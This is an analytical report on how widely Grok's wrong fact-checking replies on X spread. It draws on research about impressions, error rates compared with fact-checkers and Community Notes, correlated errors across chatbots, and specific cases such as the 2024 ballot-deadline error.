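Fact-checked rumours spread more, but their reach is also very uneven. DeVerna and colleagues report that about two thirds of the cascades from Vosoughi and colleagues (84,221) had no retweets. These made up less than 2% of the 4.5 million tweets.

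Impressions can be even more concentrated. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 misleading posts on X that had received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. The posts had more than 168 billion impressions in total, or about 2 million each. The average post in this group had as many impressions as about 46,000 Grok replies with the median 44 impressions. A study of a few hundred wrong replies could therefore miss the ones that do most of the harm, and its average would be a poor basis for estimating the total.

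People seldom share the posts they see. Users reposted the 82,076 posts about 115 million times, or once for every 1,460 impressions. If people shared a chatbot's error at that rate, each repost would have to lead to roughly 1,460 new impressions to keep the cascade from shrinking. The rate for a chatbot's replies could be quite different, since these posts were unusually popular and the notes discouraged some sharing.

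### False posts made with AI

Drolsbach and colleagues also compared AI-generated misleading posts with other misleading posts. They used a language model to identify posts whose notes described the content as AI-generated, and found 6,024 (7.3%). Most contained a picture or video. These posts did better than the rest, but the gap was smaller once the researchers controlled for topic, tone, type of media, the author's followers and other characteristics.

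| AI-generated posts compared with other misleading posts | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

The accounts behind the AI-generated posts had fewer followers than those behind other misleading posts, averaging about 596,000 compared with 882,000, and were newer, at 6.9 years old compared with 8.3. A few celebrities probably pull both follower averages up, since hardly any ordinary user has half a million followers. Where the researchers could estimate political leaning, the accounts behind AI-generated posts leaned somewhat further to the right, at 0.27 compared with 0.19 on a scale from −1 (Democrat) to +1 (Republican).

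Wider spread doesn't necessarily mean more people were fooled. AI-generated posts were nearly twice as likely as the others to be about entertainment (19% against 10%) and much less likely to be about health (4% against 11%). A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others. Some people presumably shared them as jokes.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, reached a similar result with more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, extending to January 2026. They compared AI-generated pictures and videos with edited ones and with *miscaptioned* ones, which are real but falsely described. They then took each month's top 1% of posts by combined likes, reposts and replies. AI-generated pictures were 1.56 times as common in this group as among all the pictures, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times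 as common as among all the videos. Miscaptioned pictures and videos were slightly under-represented, at 0.91 and 0.97.

Much of the AI posts' advantage came from likes. They drew fewer reposts and replies per like than miscaptioned posts did. A like can lead the platform to show a post to more people, though it doesn't pass the post to the user's followers as a repost does. Miscaptioned media were still far more common, making up 60% of the pictures and 76% of the videos.

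Both studies include only posts on which somebody wrote a note, so they miss any AI-generated picture that fooled everyone. The timing of notes may also explain part of the difference in spread. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. Notes reduce sharing once they appear, so the longer delay would give AI-generated videos more time to spread.

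The bigger difficulty is that the wide sharing of these AI-generated pictures and videos doesn't show that people share a chatbot's errors. A person chose each picture or video, often from several attempts, and posted it to an audience. A mistaken reply from Grok is usually text, and nobody picked it because it would spread well.

### Why a chatbot's error probably needs a human carrier

Novelty is one of several things that seem to help a post spread. Vosoughi and colleagues compared rumours with the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the 60 days before retweeting the rumours. False rumours were more novel than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets. *Online propagation of emotions*, which studied 91,868 retweet cascades after celebrity suicides, found that different negative emotions had different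 effects on cascade size.

Posts also tend to spread further when their author has a large audience. Drolsbach and colleagues found that posts from accounts with more followers got more reposts, and Goel and colleagues linked popularity to the size of the largest single broadcast. But a large audience isn't essential, since false news spread widely on Twitter even though the accounts spreading it had fewer followers.

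A plain statement of the wrong registration deadline, several replies down in a thread, gives people little reason to share it. Although the chatbot is famous, its typical reply gets only a few dozen impressions. To travel far beyond its thread, such an error should usually need a person to repost it, post a screenshot or repeat the claim in their own words. If that person has a million followers, the size of the original thread hardly matters.

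Spreading an error also takes some effort. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, a 2018 study of 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, found that cascades grew more slowly when taking part required more work. A repost takes a tap or two, while a screenshot with a new caption takes longer. The extra effort should hold back dull errors more than shocking or funny ones, which people are more willing to put work into sharing.

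Grok's errors can reach larger audiences through Community Notes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people who write these notes often link to Grok's replies, or to conversations with Grok or ChatGPT, as evidence. If Grok is wrong and raters approve the note anyway, an error from an obscure reply appears under a popular post, where it looks like a correction.

The idea that errors need a carrier is an inference from how people share other people's posts, since none of these researchers followed a chatbot's errors from one user to the next. It applies only to cascades, because false trend summaries and correlated errors can reach many people without anyone sharing them.

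X could test whether wrong replies need people to spread them by checking its own records of how each impression came about. They would not if X's recommendations often showed them to large audiences outside their threads before anyone had reposted or copied them. A wrong reply could also do harm without spreading, by confirming the false post above it and making readers more willing to share that post. Researchers could test this by comparing false posts that Grok wrongly confirmed with similar posts that it never answered, to see whether reposts rose after the reply. If they did, counting only the reply's own impressions would leave out much of the harm.

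## How many people see a chatbot's public replies

Very few people see most of Grok's public replies. Bobek and colleagues searched X for Grok's posts minute by minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and traced each one back to the question it answered. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. The researchers suggest that the person who asked is usually the main reader. But that person probably accounts for only a few of the 44 impressions, so a typical reply may still appear on a few dozen other screens.

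The typical audience looked even smaller later that year. Mei and colleagues sampled English-language replies from mid-August to mid-November and checked them 48 hours later. Half had 20 or fewer impressions. About 75% had no likes, 57% had no replies and 95% had no reposts. The drop from 44 to 20 may not be real, because the earlier sample covered all languages and its replies may have had more than two days to collect impressions.

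The replies have small audiences partly because of where they appear. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the post at the top of the thread had a median of 39,304 impressions, about 2,000 times as many as the median reply. Only 6.4% of requests started a thread, and about half came below at least two other posts. The people asking had a median of 184 followers, and they asked a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most of its readers had probably moved on.

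The posts that people ask about are often very popular. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, they averaged about 1.25 million impressions. Most people who see a false post never find out what Grok said about it, so only a small part of the post's audience is misled by a wrong reply or helped by a correct one.

### Why the average is much higher than the median

The mean in Mei and colleagues' sample was 147 impressions, more than seven times the median. The distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few replies have so many impressions that they pull the average far above the typical value. The less popular half of the replies, with 20 impressions or fewer each, account for at most 7% of all impressions. At most 1.5% of replies can have reached 10,000 impressions, because a larger share would have pushed the mean above 147.

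Likes can be even more uneven. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025. They compared Grok's replies with replies written by people, leaving out the first post of each thread because it usually gets far more attention than the replies.

| Average per reply | People | Grok |
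|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Bookmarks | 2.54 | 2.19 |

Replies can average 38.8 likes even when the median is zero. For example, if 999 out of 1,000 replies average 0.78 likes, the mean in Mei and colleagues' sample, and the remaining one gets 38,000, the mean of all 1,000 is 38.8 and the median can still be zero. The data from Migliarini and colleagues seem to be about this uneven. The margin of error they give for the 38.8, based on some 400,000 Grok replies, implies a standard deviation of roughly 650 likes.

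The two samples must contain different kinds of replies, because a few extremely popular replies don't explain why one team's average is 50 times the other's. If one Grok reply in 1,000 had 38,000 likes, Mei and colleagues should have found about 35 such replies among the 35,375 they checked, and their average would have been far higher.

Mei and colleagues sampled individual replies, taking more of them at busier hours. Migliarini and colleagues sampled up to 300 conversations in most six-hour periods and kept the chain of posts leading up to Grok's answer. A long argument in which people tagged Grok ten times could therefore add ten replies to their data. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour busy or controversial threads. The 0.78 is a better guide to Grok's replies as a whole than their average, which better describes those threads.

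Migliarini and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare Grok with people in the same thread. Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The averages in the table give larger gaps, of 29% and 43%, because a few very popular posts strongly affect them. The model reduces that effect by using the logarithm of each count plus one. Its percentages therefore refer to the count plus one, so a drop from 1 like to 0.83 is an 8.3% reduction in the model, although it is a 17% drop in likes.

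Grok's posts and human posts differ little in likes. If someone picked one of each at random from the whole dataset, the chance that Grok's post had more likes would differ by about 0.6 percentage points from the chance that the human post did.

The gap in replies is larger, but the way the researchers collected the threads may have caused much of it. They started from one of Grok's answers and worked upwards, from each post to the one it replied to. Every human post they found this way had at least one reply, the one that led them to it, while Grok's answer at the bottom of the chain could have none. Going from one reply to none lowers the count plus one from two to one, a 50% drop, so this difference alone could produce a gap as large as 37.5%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people are less willing to answer a chatbot.

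### Total reach

The median describes a typical reply but can't give the total reach of many replies. The total depends on the mean:

total impressions = number of replies × mean impressions per reply

During the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation. That is about 155 times the 44,000 impressions that 1,000 Grok replies would get in total if each got the median of 44.

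But 1,000 replies picked at random would probably include a few popular ones. At the mean of 147 impressions per reply, they would have 147,000 impressions in total, and it would take about 46,000 replies to match the video. In the autumn of 2025, Grok posted that many replies in English about every five and a half hours.

Over a week, the same rate comes to about 1.4 million English replies and 210 million impressions, equivalent to 31 such videos. If every reply had received the median of 20 impressions, the total would have been only 29 million. Grok's public replies therefore have a large combined audience, although almost every reply has a tiny one and the replies cover all sorts of subjects. A single false claim can reach many people this way only if many people ask about it or one of the answers becomes popular.

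Even a famous fake may not attract enough questions for a chatbot's answers to reach most of its viewers. Users tagged Grok 353 times about the airport video, and DFRLab found 312 answers, some calling the video fake and others treating it as real. At 147 impressions each, the answers would have had about 46,000 in total, or 0.7% of the video's views. They would have needed about 2,200 each to reach a tenth of the video's views. Replies under such a popular video may well have done better than average, but most viewers probably saw the video without any verdict from Grok.

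The true mean could be well above 147 impressions, because a sample can easily miss the most popular replies. A single reply with a million impressions would have raised the mean in Mei and colleagues' sample from 147 to about 175. If one reply in 100,000 gets 5 million impressions, such replies add 50 to the true mean, but a sample of 35,375 replies has a 70% chance of including none.

The harm also depends on which replies are popular:

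exposures to wrong answers = number of replies × share that are wrong × mean impressions of the wrong ones

Suppose 10% of the English replies are wrong. If the wrong replies are as popular as the rest, they get 21 million of the 210 million weekly impressions. If they average three times as many impressions as Grok's replies overall, they get 63 million. This could happen if Grok makes more mistakes during breaking news, when threads are also busier. Wrong replies could also get fewer than 21 million impressions, if the most popular replies are mostly correct. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues checked whether the replies were right, so their data can't be used to tell which of these is closest to the truth.

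Grok's replies are rarely reposted, but their repost rate per impression may not be much lower than that of other posts. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 4.8% of replies had at least one repost, and the average reply had 147 impressions. That is at least one repost per 3,100 impressions, and more if some replies had several. The misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had one repost per 1,460 impressions. Small audiences may therefore explain most of the lack of reposts, in which case a reply that reached a large audience could start a cascade.

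### What people ask Grok to check

The largest count of fact-checking requests is in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers every English-language request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot they can also tag, between February and September 2025. There were 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The researchers also compared the bots' verdicts on the same posts and checked 100 posts against human fact-checkers' ratings. The human fact-checkers agreed with each bot a little more than half the time. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks affected what people believed.

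The 7.6% is much lower than the 17.8% and 21.7% that the other teams found, probably mainly because the definitions differ. Mei and colleagues let a request fall into several categories, so a question that was partly a fact-check and partly a request for information counted as both. Renault and colleagues counted only fact-checks in English, so their percentage will be too low if the total number of interactions included other languages. In all three studies, fact-checks were a minority of requests.

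The most common message to Grok in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, which cited an earlier version of Renault and colleagues' paper. During a crisis, fact-checking can make up much more of the traffic. DFRLab found about 450,000 posts by Grok in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly 130,000 of them concerned the war, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verifying claims.

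Renault and colleagues found that X users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true of those who ask Perplexity. Both Democrats and Republicans ask more often about posts written by Republicans. A mistake about a political claim may therefore reach a different audience depending on which chatbot makes it.

Many requests come from people who want support in an argument. In 18.9% of the interactions that Mei and colleagues classified, the user asked Grok to back up their position, and in 13.5% the user argued with Grok. The researchers also assigned Grok a single role in each interaction, and in 42.8% that role was to take a side on a disputed claim or decide whether it was true. The few dozen people who see such an answer may include people on both sides of the dispute, who are more likely to read it closely than someone scrolling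 past.

The number of people who rely on Grok regularly is harder to estimate. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their sample had asked Grok only once, and they describe its adoption as widespread but shallow. However, they sampled replies, so someone who had asked many times could appear in the data just once. Their search returned 452,045 posts by Grok from almost three months, about as many as DFRLab found in four days of June, so they probably had only a small fraction of the total. If they had collected one reply in 20 and every user had asked ten times, 79% of the users in the sample would have appeared only once.

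Grok's answers cover many posts that nobody else has checked. *Fact-check?* (2026) followed 29,294 posts that drew 30,390 requests to Grok, or little more than one each. For 84.4% of the posts, nobody had written a Community Note of any kind. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post on which X displayed a note. If the answers are right, the thousands of people who asked about obscure posts got help that Community Notes probably would not have given them.

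However, a displayed note has a much larger audience than a reply, because everyone who sees the post can see the note. Thirty replies with the average 147 impressions each total about 4,400, and a note matches that once its post gets 4,400 impressions after the note appears. In Bobek and colleagues' data, posts with a helpful note averaged 4.2 million impressions, though some of these came before the note appeared.

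A small number of posts attract far more fact-checking requests than the rest. In March 2026, *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced Indicator's public tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language requests. For each post, the tracker lists the number of fact-checks requested, the median Grok reply and any Community Notes attached or proposed. The median reply is the middle one by time of posting, so it isn't necessarily the one that most people saw.

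Mantzarlis writes that tens of thousands of people ask Grok for a fact-check every day. He advises against trusting its answers on breaking news, but argues that a large number of requests about a post is a good sign that it contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Tracking these requests can therefore be useful to fact-checkers even when Grok is wrong.

The tracker could also help researchers find the rare replies with large audiences, since the posts it lists are among the most likely to have them. Researchers would still need to collect each reply's impression count, because the number of requests doesn't measure how many people read the answers. If 300 people ask about one post, they may all get answers that almost nobody else sees.

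### Audiences that the counts leave out

Impression counts for Grok's replies leave out people who see an answer elsewhere, such as in a screenshot. The Quint, an Indian news site, described an argument on X about schooling in Indian states. A user had asked Grok to check a woman's post, and because the answer seemed to support her, she posted a screenshot of it in her defence.

Quotes are easier to trace than screenshots because X links the quoting post to the original. Quotes are also the only measure in the table on which Grok did better than people, averaging 0.68 per reply compared with 0.55. Mei and colleagues saw users quoting Grok's earlier posts to support a point instead of asking again. A quote by an account with a million followers could expose more people to an answer than 1,000 median replies. To measure this exposure, researchers would have to add up the impressions of every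 quoting post, and they would still miss people who repeated the answer in their own words.

Some replies disappear before researchers can count their impressions. After 48 hours, Mei and colleagues could find only 85% of the replies they had collected. They spot-checked the missing ones and found that the request was usually gone too. People may delete a request because Grok's answer embarrassed them, either by being wrong or by proving them wrong. If wrong answers were more likely to disappear, the remaining replies would make Grok look more accurate than it was.

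There is no public count of private answers, so if Grok gave a million people the same wrong explanation privately, it would not appear in any of these studies. The studies' counts also exclude Grok's summaries of trending topics.

All of these figures come from X. The number of people who see a reply depends heavily on how an app orders and displays conversations, so a median of 44 or 20 on X isn't much of a guide to the audience for Meta AI's public answers on Threads. The option to hide Meta AI's replies should reduce impressions, while the profile that collects all its answers should add some.

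Even on X, the figures may be out of date. Grok's traffic grew quickly during 2025, from about 4,700 posts an hour in three languages during the war in June to about 8,500 replies an hour in English alone that autumn. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began giving priority to replies from accounts the reader follows in July 2026. If the change applies to Grok, its answers may now appear higher for people who follow it and lower for everyone else. The mean could change a lot even if the median hardly moved, because the mean depends so much on a few busy threads.

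## How often the replies are wrong, and whether they are wrong together

The harm that Grok's public replies do depends largely on how often they are wrong. Estimated error rates for Grok and its rivals range from 5% to well over a third. Much of that variation arises because the research teams asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

### Agreement with fact-checkers

For 100 posts, Renault and colleagues compared the verdicts in the bots' public replies with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

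The 45.5% figure is not Grok's error rate, because the fact-checkers also disagreed among themselves in 36% of comparisons, and in each of those at least one of them was wrong or the post had no clear answer. A later version of the study used three ratings (true, false and uncertain). Calling a false post uncertain then counts as much as a disagreement with the fact-checker as calling it true, but does much less harm.

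A rough correction is possible. Suppose that every post has one right rating out of three, that a fact-checker picks it with probability q, and that mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other two ratings. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² / 2

which comes to 0.64 when q is about 0.79. Even a bot that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only 79% of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 54.5% means that it was right about 65% of the time, and Perplexity was right about 69% of the time. Both would be worse than a single professional, but Grok would be wrong on about 35% of posts, not 45.5%.

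The true gap may be even smaller. The later version of *Fact-check?*, from September 2026, covers 188 posts that both bots answered and three hired fact-checkers rated. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The same correction raises these figures to 73% for Grok and 75% for a fact-checker.

Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its API, the interface that lets programmers send questions to a model. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Their rate of agreement was not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves. The API versions may have been newer, or may have answered later, when more information about each claim was online. Researchers can also send an API a more careful question than "is this true?", while the bot on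 X has to reply quickly and briefly. An audit that uses the API may therefore overstate the accuracy of Grok's replies on X.

### Agreement with Community Notes

The first version of the same study, from December 2025, also compared the bots with Community Notes. The bots largely agreed with the notes, but they called 21% to 28% of the posts that notes deemed misleading true, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

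The data in *Fact-check?* allow a similar calculation for January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on about 800 posts that had a displayed note and called 152 of them (19%) true. Some of those verdicts were probably right. A language model classified 57% of the 171 notes on those 152 posts as saying the central claim was false, and another 37% as objecting only to framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. If the notes in the first group were right, Grok wrongly confirmed about 11% of the 800 posts.

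Comparing Grok with displayed notes can show when it accepts a misleading post, but not when it rejects a true one. X never displays a note that defends a post, so a bot that called everything false would get a perfect score. A voter is as badly served when Grok rejects the correct registration deadline as when it confirms a wrong one. Of the posts Grok judged true or false, it called 51.4% true, but it may still have rejected some true ones. When *Fact-check?* had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts, the model disputed 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" ones.

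### Fakes in war and in the news

DFRLab used its roughly 130,000 Grok posts about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran to map what people were asking. It did not grade the posts for accuracy, so they don't provide an error rate. Its evidence of mistakes comes from a handful of viral posts where many people had tagged Grok.

The AI-generated video of a destroyed airport is the clearest case. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some quoted text that wasn't in the video. Grok did better with a post claiming that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. In the more than 170 answers DFRLab examined about that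 post, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

Full Fact has tested newer models on a wider range of claims. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Grok got something wrong on 23 of the 33 claims in the first group. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were correct, so these counts can't be turned into an error rate. The claims were also harder than average, because fact-checkers pick claims that are fooling people.

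OpenAI objected that people using ChatGPT don't reach it through an API, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. X did not comment.

The objection about links is serious because a chatbot that can't open the link has to guess what the picture shows, whereas someone who tags Grok on X does so right under the picture. Google's retest is less convincing because Full Fact had published its articles by then and Gemini could find them. Using an API also doesn't necessarily make every chatbot look worse, since Grok did better through its API in the study by Renault and colleagues.

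### Tests of newer models

The 2025 figures describe models that the companies have since replaced. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, has tested the leading chatbots on false claims in the news for several years, so its results give some idea of the trend. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over that year the companies made their chatbots refuse fewer questions and let them search the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that both changes made some answers more accurate but also led the chatbots to repeat more falsehoods.

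NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at a little over 28% in January 2026. That may not be a real improvement, because the rate varies widely between tests. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put it at 20%, just a month before it reached 35%. The January test checked 11 chatbots on ten false claims, for a total of 110 answers. The standard error would be about 4 percentage points if the chatbots' failures were unrelated, but about 14 points if they all failed on the same claims, which is enough to explain most of these swings.

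The most recent test had better results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so in many cases somebody had probably published a rebuttal before NPR reported the results in late August.

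Chatbots also do well when a news article contains the answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. Grok 4 got 95.0% right. In a parallel test without answer choices, the chatbots' accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower. When the researchers added a false detail to some of the questions, Grok 4 got 70.0% of these right and GPT-5 got 19.0%. Questions that people ask about a false post are much like these, because they already contain the error.

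Forum AI asked four chatbots, including Grok, more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Counting every factual error is stricter than counting only wrong conclusions, since a long answer can get a date wrong and still reach the right conclusion. But a wrong date could make a voter who asks about a registration deadline miss it.

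For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers gave outdated rules as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

### Whether different chatbots make the same mistake

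Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining 33.8%, one presumably gave a less definite verdict than the other.

When one bot rates a claim true and the other rates it false, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 13.6%. These contradictions also show that the bots don't share all their errors.

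The 52.6% agreement rate is harder to interpret, since two bots may agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Given the rough accuracy figures from earlier, 65% for Grok and 69% for Perplexity, the bots would agree about 50% of the time if their errors were unrelated and about 95% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The actual rate is near the low end, which suggests that in 2025 the two bots mostly made separate mistakes. This is only a hint, because the accuracy figures come from 100 posts and some of the disagreement must come from one bot being more cautious than the other.

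In early 2026 the Perplexity model agreed with 82% of the definite Grok verdicts it could assess. The 52.6% figure includes uncertain verdicts too, so the higher number doesn't show that the two models had become more alike. *Fact-check?* warns that such agreement overstates accuracy if both models err in the same direction.

In Full Fact's list of errors, models from at least two companies made the same mistake on 12 of the 33 claims, and Grok was one of them in ten cases. In seven of the 12, the models called a fake image or video real, and there is only one way to get that question wrong. The agreement means more in the other five, because the models gave the same specific false story. For example, Grok and two Gemini models all said that a video of a gas explosion in Russia showed a fire in Belfast.

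The models most likely took the story from the posts they were checking. When they produced their own explanations, their mistakes tended to differ. For example, Grok identified a traffic jam in Armenia as people fleeing fuel shortages in Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

False news reports can also mislead several chatbots at once. In June 2025 a rumour spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after it appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed it, so anyone who used one to check the other would have become more confident in a false claim. If each of the 11 chatbots had a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, six or more would fail only about 1% of the time. However, NewsGuard may have picked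 this example because it was striking.

Models share more errors on exam-style questions, where no misleading post can explain the errors. If two models both got a question wrong and chose at random among three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially more often than that when both were wrong, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

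Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be the same across models. Exam results are an imperfect guide to public replies, though, because bots on X can search for evidence and may find different pages.

### One chatbot that contradicts itself

Grok's answers about the airport video show that a single model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. People who asked before the note appeared did not all get the same answer, and about two thirds of the answers did not confirm the damage.

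The errors were not independent in the sense used in the earlier arithmetic either. Someone who got a wrong answer about this video and asked again had a 31% chance of being told again that Tel Aviv's airport had been hit. If Grok is wrong about 10% of all questions, that is about three times its usual error rate. A second answer was still useful, but less so than if every question were equally hard.

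Contradictory answers also let people choose the one they like. With 31% of replies confirming the video, a person who asked three times before the note appeared had about a 67% chance of getting at least one that did, and could then post a screenshot of it. People who saw the screenshot would have no way of knowing that others who asked had gotten a different answer.

Grok still contradicted itself in early 2026. In the *Fact-check?* data, it gave 233 posts both a "true" and a "false" verdict. At most 4,530 posts had more than one such verdict, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of them. A language model classified the answers and may have misread a few, so the real number of contradictions may be somewhat smaller.

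### Why breaking news and pictures are hard

A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on whether it finds the right source. In the Stanford HAI test, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or answered from a related article that gave different facts. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims. Reasoning models did hardly any better than ordinary ones, and web search helped only some models. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those summaries could contain the verdict the model had to predict, so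 the higher score doesn't show how well models can check claims that no one has already fact-checked.

Often no fact-check exists in the first hours after an event. Of the 968 posts in the *Fact-check?* sample that eventually displayed a Community Note, only 55 had one before somebody first asked Grok about them, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that first question. Grok therefore nearly always gives its first answer without the note that might have corrected it.

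In those hours, Grok may find the false claim itself. Bobek and colleagues and Columbia Journalism Review both describe how it draws on what people are posting on X. Soon after a fake appears, most posts about it may come from people who believe it. None of these audits shows how often this causes a wrong answer. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because only 30% of the answers in *Fact-check?* named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

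Accurate reporting can mislead a chatbot too. DFRLab found that Grok cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN when it called an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv real. Their reports covered real events in the war and did not address whether the video was genuine, but Grok treated reports of similar events as evidence that it was.

Pictures and videos make this mistake easier to make. A chatbot can compare a written claim with a written source, but to check a picture it must work out what the picture shows and whether it is old, edited or artificial. A new AI-generated picture has no older original to find. Of the 33 claims on which models made mistakes before Full Fact published its articles, 27 involved a picture or video. The links in the questions probably account for some of those mistakes, and Full Fact may simply check a lot of pictures.

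Grok's answers often improve once someone has checked the claim. After the note appeared under the airport video, Grok cited it 67 times when calling the video fake, although a few answers still called it real. Full Fact found that its articles led Grok to correct several mistakes, but that Grok still accepted a fake image of a human chain around a power plant in Iran.

Fact-checkers can sometimes publish fast enough to help during a war. Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, three times on 27 February 2026. It did so 147 times the next day, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and 214 times the day after that. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had cited Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). ASL19 counted the citations without checking whether each answer was right, and it notes that Grok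 missed some fakes. It also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block AI companies' software from reading their websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they do. If an organisation blocks this software, a chatbot may be unable to find its work when someone asks about a claim it has already checked.

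## Individual errors traced from first answer to correction

Auditors count wrong answers but rarely trace what happens to them afterward. Tracing an error requires a record of who shared it, who saw it and whether a correction reached them. Journalists, fact-checkers and officials have recorded at least some of this for five errors between 2024 and 2026, along with evidence of what the chatbot did.

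A chatbot's share of the blame depends on whether it started the false claim or endorsed one that was already spreading. If it started the claim, people would not have seen it in that form without the chatbot. If it endorsed a rumour, most people who saw the rumour probably never saw the endorsement, so the rumour's view count overstates the chatbot's role.

### Ballot deadlines in nine states

Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people on several social media platforms were sharing a false claim from Grok that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states". It listed Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. All nine states still allowed changes to the candidates for president and vice president, so the Democrats could still put a new candidate on the ballot there.

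Most of what we know about this case comes from an open letter that five of these states' election officials sent to Musk on 5 August, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). At the time, only paying subscribers could use Grok, and X did not introduce its public replies until the following March. The answer spread because people captured it and posted it themselves. Keeping a chatbot's answers out of public threads therefore doesn't keep them private if someone finds them interesting enough to share.

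Grok also kept giving the wrong answer to people who asked until it was corrected on 31 July, ten days after Biden withdrew. The error spread both through copies of one answer and through new answers that repeated the mistake. Nobody has published the number of people who received it directly from Grok.

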